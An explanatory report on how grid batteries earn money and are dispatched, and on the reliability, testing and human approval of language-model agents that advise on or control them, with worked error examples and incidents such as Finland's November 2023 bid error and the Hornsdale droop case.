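# Language-model agents that advise on or control batteries and grid services: reliability, testing and human approval

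## How batteries serve the grid and where language-model agents come in

A grid battery is a large rechargeable battery, usually lithium-ion, that draws electricity from the power network at some hours and returns it at others. Most grid batteries run on conventional software that forecasts prices, computes a schedule and sends instructions to the equipment. In recent years, researchers, vendors and grid operators have begun to add language-model agents. An agent is a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, described its 2024 work on a system called eGridGPT as the first research to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room.

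Some agents only explain data to staff. Others recommend how much power a plant should deliver, and in some trials agents issue the instruction themselves. A wrong instruction can lose the owner money or breach a contract to support the grid. A large enough error, or one that many batteries follow at once, can also push voltage or frequency out of limits. People in the field disagree about how much authority agents should have given these risks.

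### Power, energy and balance

Power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a battery delivers or absorbs electricity. Energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the amount it holds. A full 50 MW, 100 MWh battery empties in two hours at full power and in five hours at 20 MW. A battery's state of charge is the energy left as a share of usable capacity. If this battery starts at 60%, five minutes of discharge at 20 MW removes about 1.7 MWh and lowers its state of charge to a little over 58%.

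Dispatch means both the instruction that sets how much power a plant produces or absorbs at a given time and the plant's resulting behaviour. A setpoint is the target value sent to a device's controller, such as 20 MW of discharge.

A grid's wires store no useful amount of energy, so generation has to match consumption second by second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is nominally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. In a conventional grid, the frequency follows the speed of heavy rotating generators. When consumers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the generators' rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. If the frequency moves too far from its nominal value, automatic relays start to disconnect customers or generators.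 Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and usually add no rotating mass, so a mismatch changes the frequency faster as they replace older plants. *Energy Storage as a Multi-Use Asset* (Sossan, 2026) lists this loss of inertia among the reasons grids need fast, controllable resources.

Small differences in controller settings can weaken control of grid frequency. In a presentation on the experience of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), Scott (2024) describes how power stations there set their controllers to ignore frequency deviations of up to 0.15 Hz. This left too little automatic response near the nominal frequency, and the slower corrections that AEMO sent out were ineffective. AEMO regained control by requiring plants to respond to deviations beyond 0.015 Hz.

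Voltage varies by location, whereas the whole interconnected network shares one frequency. The European standard EN 50160 allows voltage to vary by 10% either side of the nominal value, or from 207 to 253 volts at a 230-volt socket. Sossan notes that outside that range, equipment may be damaged or switch off, and solar inverters often disconnect. A battery at the end of a weak line lowers the voltage around it when it charges at high power and raises it when it discharges.

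### How a battery earns money

The simplest income is arbitrage, which means charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is dear. In Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, batteries do most of their charging around midday, when solar output peaks, and most of their discharging between 16:00 and 21:00. Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (2026) puts the average gap between their buying and selling prices at AU$51 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026, against AU$342 a year earlier. One full discharge a day would thus have brought the example battery about AU$5,100 before losses, down from AU$34,200. (The losses are not trivial. The same article gives average charging of 574 MW and average discharging of 476 MW, so about 83 MWh came back for every 100 that went in.)

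Average earnings don't show the short periods that matter most. On 21 and 22 June 2026, low wind and transmission limits briefly pushed prices in South Australia to the legal cap of AU$20,300 per MWh. At that price, five minutes of full discharge from the example battery are worth about AU$84,600, more than the battery earns in two weeks of ordinary cycles. An owner whose battery was empty earned none of this, and one whose battery was charging paid the capped price for electricity.

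Nobody forecasts such moments reliably. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's NEM BESS fleet earns AU$29 million in August*, the country's grid batteries earned 54% of what a trader with perfect foresight would have made in August, up from 48% in July. The prospect of narrowing that gap is a large part of the commercial appeal of any new decision software, including agents.

Grid services, which are paid commitments to help keep frequency or voltage within limits, are the other main source of market income. The most common is reserve power, where the owner promises to inject or absorb a certain amount of power on request. Reserve markets often pay both for standing ready and for the energy actually called on. Sossan rates batteries as excellent for the fastest services, because their output changes almost at once, and less suitable for slow reserves that run long enough to drain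 them. A battery's inverters can also supply reactive power, which transfers no net energy but raises or lowers the local voltage.

These commitments compete with arbitrage for the same stored energy. If the example battery's owner has sold 20 MW of reserve that may have to run for an hour, the battery must hold at least 20 MWh. A trader who sells down to a 10% state of charge at the evening peak makes money on the energy but leaves the grid operator with half the reserve it is counting on.

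Batteries' mix of income varies considerably between markets. In the second quarter of 2026, Australian batteries earned AU$52.8 million from arbitrage and AU$4.8 million from frequency services. In California, Modo Energy's *CAISO battery storage in 2026* (2026) finds that most batteries get over half their revenue from contracts that pay them to be available when the system is short of power. According to figures in CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring Update* (2025), income from the Californian market itself fell from $78 per kilowatt in 2023 to $53 in 2024, or from $3.9 million to $2.65 million a year for a 50 MW battery. In many markets, participants also pay an imbalance charge if they deliver more or less energy than they sold.

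Wholesale and reserve markets typically set minimum bids of several megawatts, far more than any household can offer. Small batteries therefore reach these markets through an aggregator (also called a virtual power plant operator), a company that controls many small devices and sells their combined flexibility. Together, home batteries can provide a lot of storage. Those installed under one Australian subsidy programme totalled 11,321 MWh by the end of June 2026, as much as 113 of the example battery.

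### From the trading desk to the cells

Several layers of control lie between a decision to discharge a battery and the chemistry that delivers the power. Each layer is faster than the one above it until the last, which is there for protection.

| Layer | What it does | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trading or scheduling software | Plans charging and discharging, submits bids | Day-ahead to minutes |
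| Market or system operator | Sends each plant a target | Minutes, with corrections every few seconds |
| Plant controller | Divides the target among the inverters | About a second or less |
| Inverter | Sets the current between cells and grid | Milliseconds |
| Battery management system | Watches cell voltage, current and temperature; disconnects the cells at their limits | Milliseconds to seconds |

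Australia's market shows how the upper layers fit together. Bids for a given day are due by 12:30 the day before, under AEMO's *Spot market operations timetable*. Each bid offers quantities of power at a set of prices. The prices are fixed after that deadline, but the owner can move quantities between them until shortly before each five-minute interval. A battery's trader uses these changes to react to news during the day.

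For every interval AEMO then runs a solver, meaning conventional software that computes a power flow or an optimal schedule from equations. AEMO's *Dispatch information* describes its purpose as maximising the value of trade subject to constraints. With demand taken as given, that comes to finding the cheapest set of targets. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the plants' targets, c₁, c₂ and so on for the prices they offered, and D for forecast demand. In simplified form the solver minimises

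c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … subject to p₁ + p₂ + … = D

and subject to a long list of further inequalities, for example that the combined effect of certain plants on a certain line may not exceed that line's limit. WattClarity's *(A first step into the complexities of) the Dispatch Interval* (2025) explains that other programs calculate those limits beforehand, from measured flows, equipment ratings and the status of switches. If no set of targets can satisfy every constraint, the solver applies a penalty price to each violation and returns the next-best answer, since a market without any answer would be worse.

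The whole sequence takes about 35 seconds by WattClarity's estimate, and plants receive their targets some 20 seconds into the interval to which they apply. Then it starts again. There are 288 five-minute intervals in a day, so the owner of the example battery faces 288 dispatch decisions daily and over 105,000 a year. Software that chose wrongly once in a thousand times would err about twice a week. Each choice also has its own price tag, since AEMC's *Five Minute Settlement Final Determination*, a rule by the Australian Energy Market Commission, cut the period for financial settlement from 30 minutes to the same five. (Other markets keep other clocks. A quarter of an hour is usual in Europe.)

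Within the interval, faster layers take over. Scott reports that AEMO compares each plant's output with its expected path every four seconds, and automatic frequency response makes up for the errors. The plant controller and inverters follow the setpoint while reacting to the frequency and voltage they measure. The last layer, the battery management system, protects only the cells. An order to charge at 50 MW during a power shortage can be well within all its limits, even though it is bad for the grid and ruinous for the owner.

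Operators of transmission networks depend on one more calculation. They cannot measure every voltage and flow, and the meters they have are noisy and sometimes fail. They therefore work from a state estimate, a computed picture of the voltages and flows across the network. The standard method looks for the set of voltages x that best fits all the readings at once, by minimising the sum of

(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

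over the measurements, where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what the meter would show if the network were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters thus count for more than poor ones, and a reading that disagrees badly with all the others stands out as suspect. A power-flow solver can start from this estimate and work out what would happen if a line failed or a battery changed its output. Its answer can be exact for the equations and still wrong for the grid, if the estimate or the network model behind it is wrong.

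### What an agent is, and how it differs from the software already there

A language model writes by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment of text is and choosing one. By itself it produces only text, which takes effect through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a function's name and input values in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the function, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle as observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory, repeated until a stopping condition is met.

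Suppose a trader asks an agent whether the example battery should save energy for the evening. The agent might call one function that returns the state of charge, another that returns the price forecast, and a third that passes both to a solver and returns a schedule, then write its advice. If its builders add a fourth function that submits bids to the market, the agent can move 50 MW with the same model. An agent's authority depends far more on which functions its builders connect, and on what checks a call must pass before it takes effect, than on the model.

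Automatic bidding programs already run most large batteries, because a decision is due every five minutes. Many owners use the same few products, which in itself tends to make their batteries behave alike. Such a program forecasts prices, solves an optimisation much like the one above for a single battery, and sends revised bids without anyone looking at each one. Its objective and constraints are written as equations. It can lose money through a bad forecast, or break a commitment that nobody entered as a constraint, but it can take only a few kinds of action, all known in advance.

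An agent can use information that does not fit into an optimiser's equations, such as a maintenance notice, a contract or an email from the grid operator. It can also put together a sequence of steps that no programmer specified. Al-Refai and colleagues see this ability as a source of both greater usefulness and new kinds of failure, since errors can build up from one step to the next. Agents are also weak with numbers. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that predicting text does not enforce physical laws, and that a figure the model has made up reads just like one from a solver. Agents in this field therefore usually call solvers rather than replace them.

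Language-model agents are too slow to do the inverter's work, which happens in milliseconds. One pass through an agent's loop typically takes seconds, and a task of many steps takes minutes, which is fast enough to plan a day's operation, revise a bid or propose a setpoint. However, an agent with permission to change settings could still affect the plant's millisecond response. For example, it could change the width of the frequency band that a controller ignores, which would alter how the plant reacts from then on.

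### Four levels of authority

Four levels describe what an agent may do, here with the example battery.

1. Read and explain. The agent retrieves and summarises information, such as why yesterday's income fell short. It proposes no action.
2. Recommend. The agent proposes an action, say holding 40 MWh back for the evening, and a person who agrees carries it out with the usual tools.
3. Act after approval. The agent prepares the actual bid or setpoint, and it goes out once a person or a separate checking program has approved it.
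4. Act alone within limits. The agent sends instructions without approval of each one, inside bounds set beforehand, for instance no more than 20 MW and never below a 30% state of charge.

Moving from level 2 to level 3 can remove an important check. At level 2, a person has to enter the instruction and may notice while doing so that it makes no sense. At level 3, the instruction is already complete, and approval may take one click.

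Judging by grid operators' own statements, their agents were at levels 1 and 2 in late 2026. The California Independent System Operator began testing an assistant for reviewing planned maintenance in 2025. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote on its behalf, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that the assistant's suggestions would remain advisory and operators would keep the final decision. Khuhro (2026), an executive at the supplier, OATI, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the assistant is now in daily use and that this division of authority has not changed. Control-room assistants in Europe, such as the one from Germany's Fraunhofer institute that VDE (2026) describes, also do not intervene in the grid.

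So far, language-model agents at levels 3 and 4 are found only in trials and research designs. For example, *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dispatch agent with its own module for taking action. The Guangdong Power Grid Company helped fund the work, but the paper presents a framework and does not report on use in a control room. Conventional bidding programs have worked for years at what would count as level 4, trading all day within limits that people set.

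## How a wrong recommendation becomes a wrong dispatch

Suppose the 50 MW, 100 MWh example battery holds 40 MWh, but an agent planning the evening works from a figure of 60 MWh. The agent recommends selling 50 MWh, the most the battery can discharge in an hour, between 18:00 and 19:00. The trader agrees, the market accepts the offer, and the battery starts discharging at 50 MW at 18:00. At 18:48 it is empty. The grid operator has to find 50 MW elsewhere for the last 12 minutes, and the owner pays for the missing 10 MWh.

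Apart from that one figure, everything here worked as designed. An error can stop at several points between an agent and the battery cells, but each point stops only certain kinds of error.

| Stage | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Missing or impossible values, such as a state of charge of 140% | Plausible values that are wrong, out of date or from another battery |
| Reasoning | Little, unless a later tool result contradicts the mistake | A forgotten reserve commitment, a misread contract |
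| Tool arguments | Wrong formats, empty fields, values outside a set range | A wrong number in the right format |
| Recommendation | Whatever strikes a person as odd | Errors that look like an ordinary day's trading |
| Bid or setpoint | Quantities above the battery's rating or the firm's trading limit | Wrong quantities below those limits |
| Market closure | Nothing: the sale becomes binding | Every error still in the bid |
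| Plant controller and battery protection | Power above the equipment's rating, discharge that would harm the cells | Any instruction the equipment can safely follow |
| Delivery | Nothing, though other plants make up the difference | Every remaining error |
| Settlement | Nothing, but it exposes energy sold and not delivered | Missing reserve that the grid never needed |

### From the reading to the cells

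The wrong figure can come from the battery management system rather than the language model. No instrument measures a battery's state of charge directly, so the system estimates it from current and voltage. In lithium iron phosphate cells, the dominant type in grid batteries, the voltage barely changes between about 15% and 90% charge, so it gives little indication of how full they are. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (Brändle and Hug, 2026) notes that the resulting error can reach or exceed 20% of capacity. For the example battery, that is 20 MWh, the whole difference between 40 and 60 MWh. The agent can also use a wrong figure when the estimate is right, for instance if it mistakes a forecast of the evening's charge for the current reading.

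Who can catch the error depends on where it started. If the agent misread a correct estimate, the trader's screen still shows 40 MWh, and anyone who compares that with the agent's figure will notice the mismatch. If the estimate itself is wrong, the screen also shows 60 MWh, so comparing the two figures won't reveal the error.

A solver doesn't help in either case. The agent passes its figure to the solver, which checks that 50 MWh is less than 60 and returns a schedule that is optimal for a battery in that state. Given 40 MWh, it would have scheduled 40. *Large Language Model Assisted Optimal Bidding of BESS in FCAS Market* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that assists with optimised bids for Australian frequency services. In such a design, an optimised bid based on a wrong input from the agent can reach the market.

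The next check is a trading limit. REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy trading, requires market participants that use algorithmic trading to test and monitor their systems and to set limits that prevent erroneous orders, according to Finland's grid operator, Fingrid (2025). For a 50 MW battery, a limit equal to its rating would block an offer of 500 MW caused by an extra zero, but it would not block a mistaken offer of 50 MW.

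The owner can correct the offer at no cost until the market closes. Australia's market closes shortly before each five-minute interval, while Europe's main auction closes around noon on the day before delivery. If the owner finds the mistake later, they can only buy back the missing energy in a later market, at whatever price others ask.

If nobody finds the error, the plant controller receives and carries out a setpoint of 50 MW, which is within the inverters' rating. The battery management system allows the discharge until the cells near their lower voltage limit, then cuts the power. This protects the cells but causes the owner to break the contract. An instruction that is merely unprofitable, such as emptying the battery at noon, hours before a price spike, never triggers the protection.

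From 18:48, the power the battery delivers differs from the power the software commands. Brändle and Hug's battery model represents the two separately because they can differ in this way. A large grid can absorb a 50 MW gap from one battery through its automatic reserves, but if many batteries fail together, the grid's frequency can change. Settlement comes days or weeks later, when the market compares meter readings with sales.

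### What the error costs

The owner sold 50 MWh at $80 per MWh and receives $4,000. The imbalance charge is $1,000 for each of the 10 missing MWh, or $10,000, leaving a net loss of $6,000 for the hour. A correct offer of 40 MWh would have earned $3,200.

The mistake therefore made the owner $9,200 worse off. In general, overselling by m MWh costs

m × (imbalance price − sale price)

compared with a correct offer, here 10 × (1,000 − 80). The sale price matters little, and the imbalance price decides almost everything. A charge of $1,000 per MWh belongs to an evening when the grid is short of power. Brändle and Hug's simulation uses a much milder rule, under which a seller who falls short pays 30% more than the market price. At that rate the same mistake costs $240.

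| | Correct offer | Wrong offer, mild evening | Wrong offer, tight evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy sold | 40 MWh | 50 MWh | 50 MWh |
| Revenue at $80 per MWh | $3,200 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Imbalance price per MWh | – | $104 | $1,000 |
| Imbalance charge | $0 | $1,040 | $10,000 |
| Result | $3,200 | $2,960 | −$6,000 |

If an agent oversold by 10 MWh every evening, the accounts would look almost normal for weeks, until one evening of tight supply cost as much as 38 mild ones.

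The example leaves out energy losses, wear on the cells and what the owner paid to charge them, and it assumes that the battery can discharge completely. It also assumes that nobody spots the error in time to buy energy back, and that the battery's shortfall doesn't raise the imbalance price. Finally, it uses a single hourly price. If the market settled every quarter of an hour, the battery would deliver in full for the first three quarters and fall 10 MWh short of the 12.5 MWh due in the last, so only the imbalance price in those final 15 minutes would count. Not every market charges for imbalances in this way. Under Australian rules, for instance, disregarding a dispatch instruction without a safety reason is itself a breach.

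Errors in the other direction attract less attention because they trigger no financial charge or alarm. An agent that reads 20 MWh instead of 40 sells 20 and leaves the rest in the battery. The owner forgoes up to $1,600, depending on what the leftover energy earns later.

### Finland, November 2023

A search found no public accounts of a language-model agent sending a wrong bid or setpoint to a battery or a power grid. This is weak evidence that agents are reliable, since so few of them have the authority to send one. The nearest case comes from cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes how a social media user asked Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading bot, for a small donation and received everything it held, worth $441,000. Like the 50 MWh offer, the transfer was valid in form and wrong only in its amount,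 but a blockchain has no later market in which to undo it.

Errors by people and conventional software are better documented than agents' errors, and they took the same route an agent's error would take. The largest was by Kinect Energy, a Nordic trading firm owned by the American company World Kinect. On 23 November 2023, it offered to sell electricity in Finland that it did not have, for every hour of the following day. Nord Pool's exchange notice, *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023), puts the oversold amount at an average of 5,787 MW. Finland was consuming just above 11,000 MW at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices*.

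Kinect at first blamed an "internal system error". It later told the Finnish energy regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's output forecast by a thousand, according to the news outlet MTV Uutiset. A stand-in trader who didn't know about the error then sent the offer. Kinect had meant to buy electricity that day. Pekka Salomaa, a director at the Finnish energy industry's association, wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts. The regulator removed many details from Kinect's explanation before giving it to the news agency STT, and the published version doesn't show whether he was right.

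In the terms of the table, the error entered with the data, passed a person who had no reason to doubt the forecast, and then passed the checks on the bid. That last step is the hardest to excuse, because the offer was wildly out of proportion. Finland's government told other EU members, in Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), that it was on the order of 100 times larger than normal. The same note complains that the exchanges neither reacted during bidding nor agreed to correct the result afterwards. Yet they had apparently broken no rule. In Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024), the regulator found that Nord Pool had not violated its obligations as an exchange. (A separate Finnish investigation under REMIT was still open then.)

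The auction treated the non-existent electricity as real. Kinect had offered it at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price Nord Pool allowed. At a negative price, the seller pays the buyer. Finnish prices fell to that floor for ten hours and averaged −€203.40 per MWh over the day, according to *Bidding error sees Finnish day-ahead power price tumble to -203.40 euros/MWh*. The offer also pushed real power stations out of the auction, leaving their owners with no buyer for the next day's output and, at such prices, a strong reason to shut down. The Finnish government feared that they would shut down and that Kinect would abandon its commitments. If both had happened, the country would have had a huge electricity deficit in freezing weather.

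Neither happened, largely because there was still time before delivery. That evening the grid operator asked producers to offer their plants again in the intraday market, where participants trade after the main auction, and asked consumers to ignore the low prices (Fingrid, *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer*, 2023). Kinect bought back nearly all it had sold, in a market where offers were about €70 to €80 per MWh. By the next afternoon, the control room was working almost as on a normal weekday, according to Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023), which said the event had "threatened the stability" of the system.

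World Kinect (2024) put the cost at $48.8 million, in a year when the group's net income was $52.9 million. Most of that can be roughly accounted for from the volume and prices. An average of 5,787 MW over 24 hours is about 139,000 MWh. Selling that much at −€203.40/MWh costs about €28 million, and buying it back at €75/MWh costs about another €10 million. Most of the loss came from the sale itself, because the offer was large enough to drive down its own sale price, whereas in the worked example the loss comes from the imbalance charge.

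The outcome also depended on producers' restraint. According to the Finnish government, they could have asked for up to €10,000 per MWh in the intraday market but didn't. Finland later asked the European Commission for rules that would allow and require exchanges to correct obvious errors.

In a smaller Lithuanian case, the error went further. In September 2022 the country's grid operator, Litgrid, whose main job is to keep the grid in balance, mistakenly sold a large amount of electricity that it could not supply, this time in the intraday market itself. Lithuania's regulator, NERC (2026), which is unrelated to the North American body with the same initials, found that the sale caused a shortage in the Lithuanian system and raised the price of balancing energy. It fined Litgrid €21,500.

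A simple size limit would probably have stopped the Finnish offer. It would not catch an error like the 50 MWh sale, which is wrong by a quarter but looks like an ordinary evening trade.

### When the battery has sold reserve

With energy sales, an error at least shows up at settlement. Suppose instead that the owner has sold 50 MW of reserve for the evening and must be able to sustain it for an hour, which takes 50 MWh. The battery holds 40 MWh, but the agent reads 60 MWh and so detects no shortfall.

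On most evenings the grid operator calls for no power, so the owner collects a fee for standing ready and the meter shows no shortfall. Even a ten-minute call at full power would go well, since it uses only about 8 MWh. The shortfall appears only if a call lasts longer than 48 minutes, and a call that long comes when the grid is in serious trouble.

This happened, with a different cause, at the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery in South Australia. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022) sets out the following facts, which the owner and the regulator agreed in court. The owner sold contingency reserve, a service in which AEMO pays plants to stand by and respond automatically to events such as a power station failure. On 23 July 2019 Tesla, which helped to run the battery, updated the battery's firmware, which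 changed a setting known as droop from 1.7% to 3.7%.

Droop determines how strongly a plant responds to a change in frequency, and a higher percentage means a weaker response. The figures in the judgment fit a simple formula. If the frequency is d Hz away from 50 Hz, and the controller ignores the first 0.15 Hz, the response in MW is

100 × (d − 0.15) / (50 × droop)

At 49.5 Hz, d is 0.5. A droop of 1.7% then gives 100 × 0.35 / 0.85, or 41 MW, the amount the owner had registered with AEMO. A droop of 3.7% gives 100 × 0.35 / 1.85, or 19 MW. The battery had lost more than half its response to a given disturbance, although it was charged, connected and in working order.

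Nobody noticed the wrong setting for 78 days. On 9 October, an unplanned outage at Kogan Creek, a power station in Queensland, lowered the grid frequency, and the battery could supply no more than 46% of the reserve it had sold. The owner did not know until 12 November, when AEMO told it after analysing the event. Two days later, the setting was back at 1.7%. In the meantime, the owner had made 690 offers that did not match what the battery could do, and had fallen short on 185,738 of the 197,508 dispatch instructions for these services. Nearly all of those instructions only required the battery to be ready.

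The battery's partial response helped restore the frequency, and the case records no actual loss or damage. The owner had received AU$6.4 million for contingency services over the period and repaid AU$3.4 million. The court added a AU$900,000 penalty. The Australian regulator, AER, stressed in its statement on the case that AEMO relies on accurate offers to stabilise the frequency. The judge accepted a further argument for the penalty, that this sort of failure is hard to detect until the grid needs the service, and by then it is too late to prevent it.

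The owner's compliance programme reviewed the battery's response only after major disturbances. Nobody had considered that a firmware update might change the frequency settings, so nobody tested them afterwards. The company has since added checks after updates, real-time monitoring and, in weeks without a major event, reviews of the battery's response to smaller frequency deviations. An agent with permission to change controller settings could cause the same kind of failure. Checking its bids would not reveal the problem, because the wrong setting at Hornsdale did not change the battery's bids.

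Services that run continuously expose errors much faster. In the PJM market in the eastern United States, batteries that provide frequency regulation follow a signal from the grid operator that changes every few seconds. *Degradation-Aware Participation of Battery Storage in Frequency Regulation Markets* (Gokhale and Bhela, 2026) describes how PJM scores them. The score is 1 minus the gap between requested and delivered power, as a share of the capacity sold. If an operator has sold 20 MW and the battery delivers 4 MW when the signal calls for 20, the score is 0.2. A battery earns nothing for a five-minute interval scored below 0.25, and it can no longer take part in the market if its score stays low. A low score isn't always a mistake. In the paper's simulations, batteries deliberately run at a slightly lower score lasted 10% to 27% longer, with almost no change in revenue.

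### Selling reserve from an uncertain state of charge

Hornsdale's problem came from a wrong setting and took two days to fix. Uncertainty about the state of charge is harder to fix, and it affects conventional optimisers as much as agents. An owner has to commit to reserve in advance, and buyers usually require more than 99% reliability, according to Zapparoli, Gjorgiev and Sansavini (2025) in *Power Reserve Capacity from Virtual Power Plants with Reliability and Cost Guarantees*. At 99%, the owner may offer only as much as it can deliver in all but the worst 1% of cases, so it needs to know how bad those cases are as well as what to expect on average.

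Brändle and Hug model what this means for a battery whose charge is uncertain. They write the true state of charge as the reported value plus an error w, which changes from hour to hour as follows:

next w = a × (w + |p| × η)

Here p is the power the battery delivers or absorbs, and η is a random measurement error that is slightly positive on average. Because of that bias, errors accumulate instead of cancelling out, and they grow faster at higher power. The factor a is 1 while the battery is between 15% and 90% full, so the error persists in that range. The factor falls to zero as the battery approaches empty or full, because the voltage changes more steeply there and the management system can recalibrate its estimate.

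Selling reserve keeps a battery in the range where its charge estimate cannot be recalibrated. European primary reserve requires a battery to be able to raise or lower its output, so it needs both stored energy and unused capacity. The study simulates a 10 MW, 10 MWh battery that must be able to sustain a change in either direction for 30 minutes. Each MW of reserve therefore requires 0.5 MWh of stored energy and 0.5 MWh of unused capacity. A battery that sells all 10 MW has to stay almost exactly half full, and any error in the estimate leaves it short of one or the other.

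The obvious remedy is a safety margin at both ends of the battery's charge range. With a fixed margin of 16% of capacity, the battery can sell only about 6.8 MW of reserve. Brändle and Hug also tried an adaptive margin, which grows while the battery sits in the middle of the range and shrinks after it has been nearly full or empty. Their third method, which they call uncertainty-aware, lets the optimiser plan for these changes in the margin. It can schedule a deep charge or discharge to recalibrate the charge estimate, then sell more reserve. They tested all three methods on six months of German electricity prices from 2024.

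| Method | Net revenue | Hours short of promised reserve | Total reserve shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | €842,700 | 92.7% | 1,267.9 MWh |
| Fixed margin | €573,000 | 0% | 0 MWh |
| Adaptive margin | €648,400 | 3.8% | 16.4 MWh |
| Uncertainty-aware | €786,000 | 1.9% | 4.3 MWh |

The method that falls short of its promised reserve in most hours earns the most, though the 92.7% counts even tiny shortfalls. It earns the most partly because the revenue figures include no penalty for missing reserve, on the reasoning that full calls are rare and the shortfall would seldom show. Real accounts would not show the problem either until a long call came or the grid operator ran a test. An owner who picked a bidding agent by its first six months of income could easily pick the one that kept no margin.

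The uncertainty-aware method gives up 7% of the revenue, against 32% for the fixed margin. Its additional deep cycles cause more wear, which the study values at €12,100 instead of €7,400. A narrower fixed margin, at 3% of capacity, earned about as much as the uncertainty-aware method but met the commitment in only about half the hours.

These results come from simulations with a constant reserve price and an error model that the optimiser's margins were tuned to fit. Brändle and Hug don't guarantee that the margins would hold on a real battery. Even under these favourable conditions, their highest-earning reliable method fell short in 1.9% of hours, nearly twice the 1% that a 99% requirement would allow if every small shortfall counted. An agent that calls such an optimiser benefits from its margins. If the agent calls an optimiser that assumes the reported charge is correct, careful reasoning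 about contracts and prices won't make up for the missing energy.

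## The case for keeping language models out of numerical and safety decisions

There are four main views on how much authority agents should have over batteries and grid equipment. The strictest is that a language model may read, explain and pass requests to other software, but should not calculate a setpoint or decide whether an action is safe. The other three are that a person should approve every action, that software should approve actions after simulating them, and that agents may act alone within limits.

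Supporters of the strict view argue that conventional solvers already do the numerical work, with guarantees that a language model can't give. Their argument doesn't depend on language models usually being wrong.

### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued the closest thing this view has to an official statement, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies give owners of such equipment four principles:

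1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how the supplier built the system, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, compared with established tools, and what data it would expose.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and with tests away from live equipment first.
4. Embed oversight and failsafes, so that staff can monitor the system and fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

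In a table of risks, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can produce plausible but false information. This advice is voluntary, and it covers only physical safety, which the agencies define in terms of harm to people or property. It therefore doesn't cover a trading decision by an agent that loses $9,200 in an evening. For control in general, the agencies recommend limiting what AI does without a person in the loop.

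They also list typical uses of AI at each level of the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial system into layers. The middle column below applies these layers to a battery plant.

| Purdue level | At a battery plant | Uses of AI listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Cell sensors, circuit breakers | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Inverter controls, battery management system | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
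| 2: local supervision | Plant controller, operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant data archive | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Trading desk, offices | Language models and agents that improve business processes, analysis of plant data |

Language models appear at the top, ideally working on data that the control network sends out, with no permanent connection back into it. This leaves a gap for batteries, because the trading desk is on the business network, where the agencies accept agents, but a bid sent from there can move 50 MW within minutes.

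### What a solver guarantees

The engineering argument closes that gap, because it applies to any number that affects dispatch, wherever the software runs. Given an objective and a list of limits, a solver returns a schedule that meets every stated limit to within a tiny tolerance, or reports that no such schedule exists. It can also show how good the schedule is. The usual measure, which Hu, Zhao and Yue (2025), in *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization*, also use, is the optimality gap:

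gap = |z_P − z_D| / z_P

Here z_P is the cost of the best schedule found so far, and z_D is a cost the solver has proved no schedule can go below. If these are $100,000 and $99,900, the best possible schedule would cost at most 0.1% less than the one found.

A language model that writes a schedule directly provides no such proof. Other software can easily test the schedule against the limits, but this doesn't show how much better another schedule would have been. If the schedule fails the test, the operator still needs one that works.

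Rojas and colleagues measured the difference on 20 days of electric-car charging at a site in California. Each car has an arrival time, a departure time and an energy request, and the site may not draw more than 50 kW. The solver minimises

electricity cost + λ × energy not delivered

with λ set at $1 million per kWh. It therefore delivers as much energy as the limits allow before it looks for cheap hours. The study compared the solver with language models that wrote the whole schedule themselves, and with agents that read the same request and called the solver.

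| Average result | Peak load | Energy not delivered | Sessions fully served | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 47.4 kW | 27.8 kWh | 71% | $100.83 |
| GPT-4o alone | 76.9 kW | 209.5 kWh | 36% | $95.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 28.1 kW | 264.6 kWh | 28% | $62.84 |
| Agent with either model, calling the solver | 47.4 kW | 27.8 kWh | 71% | $100.83 |

The solver left some cars undercharged because the cap made it impossible to charge them all fully on busy days. The models' bills were lower because they failed to deliver some of the energy the cars needed.

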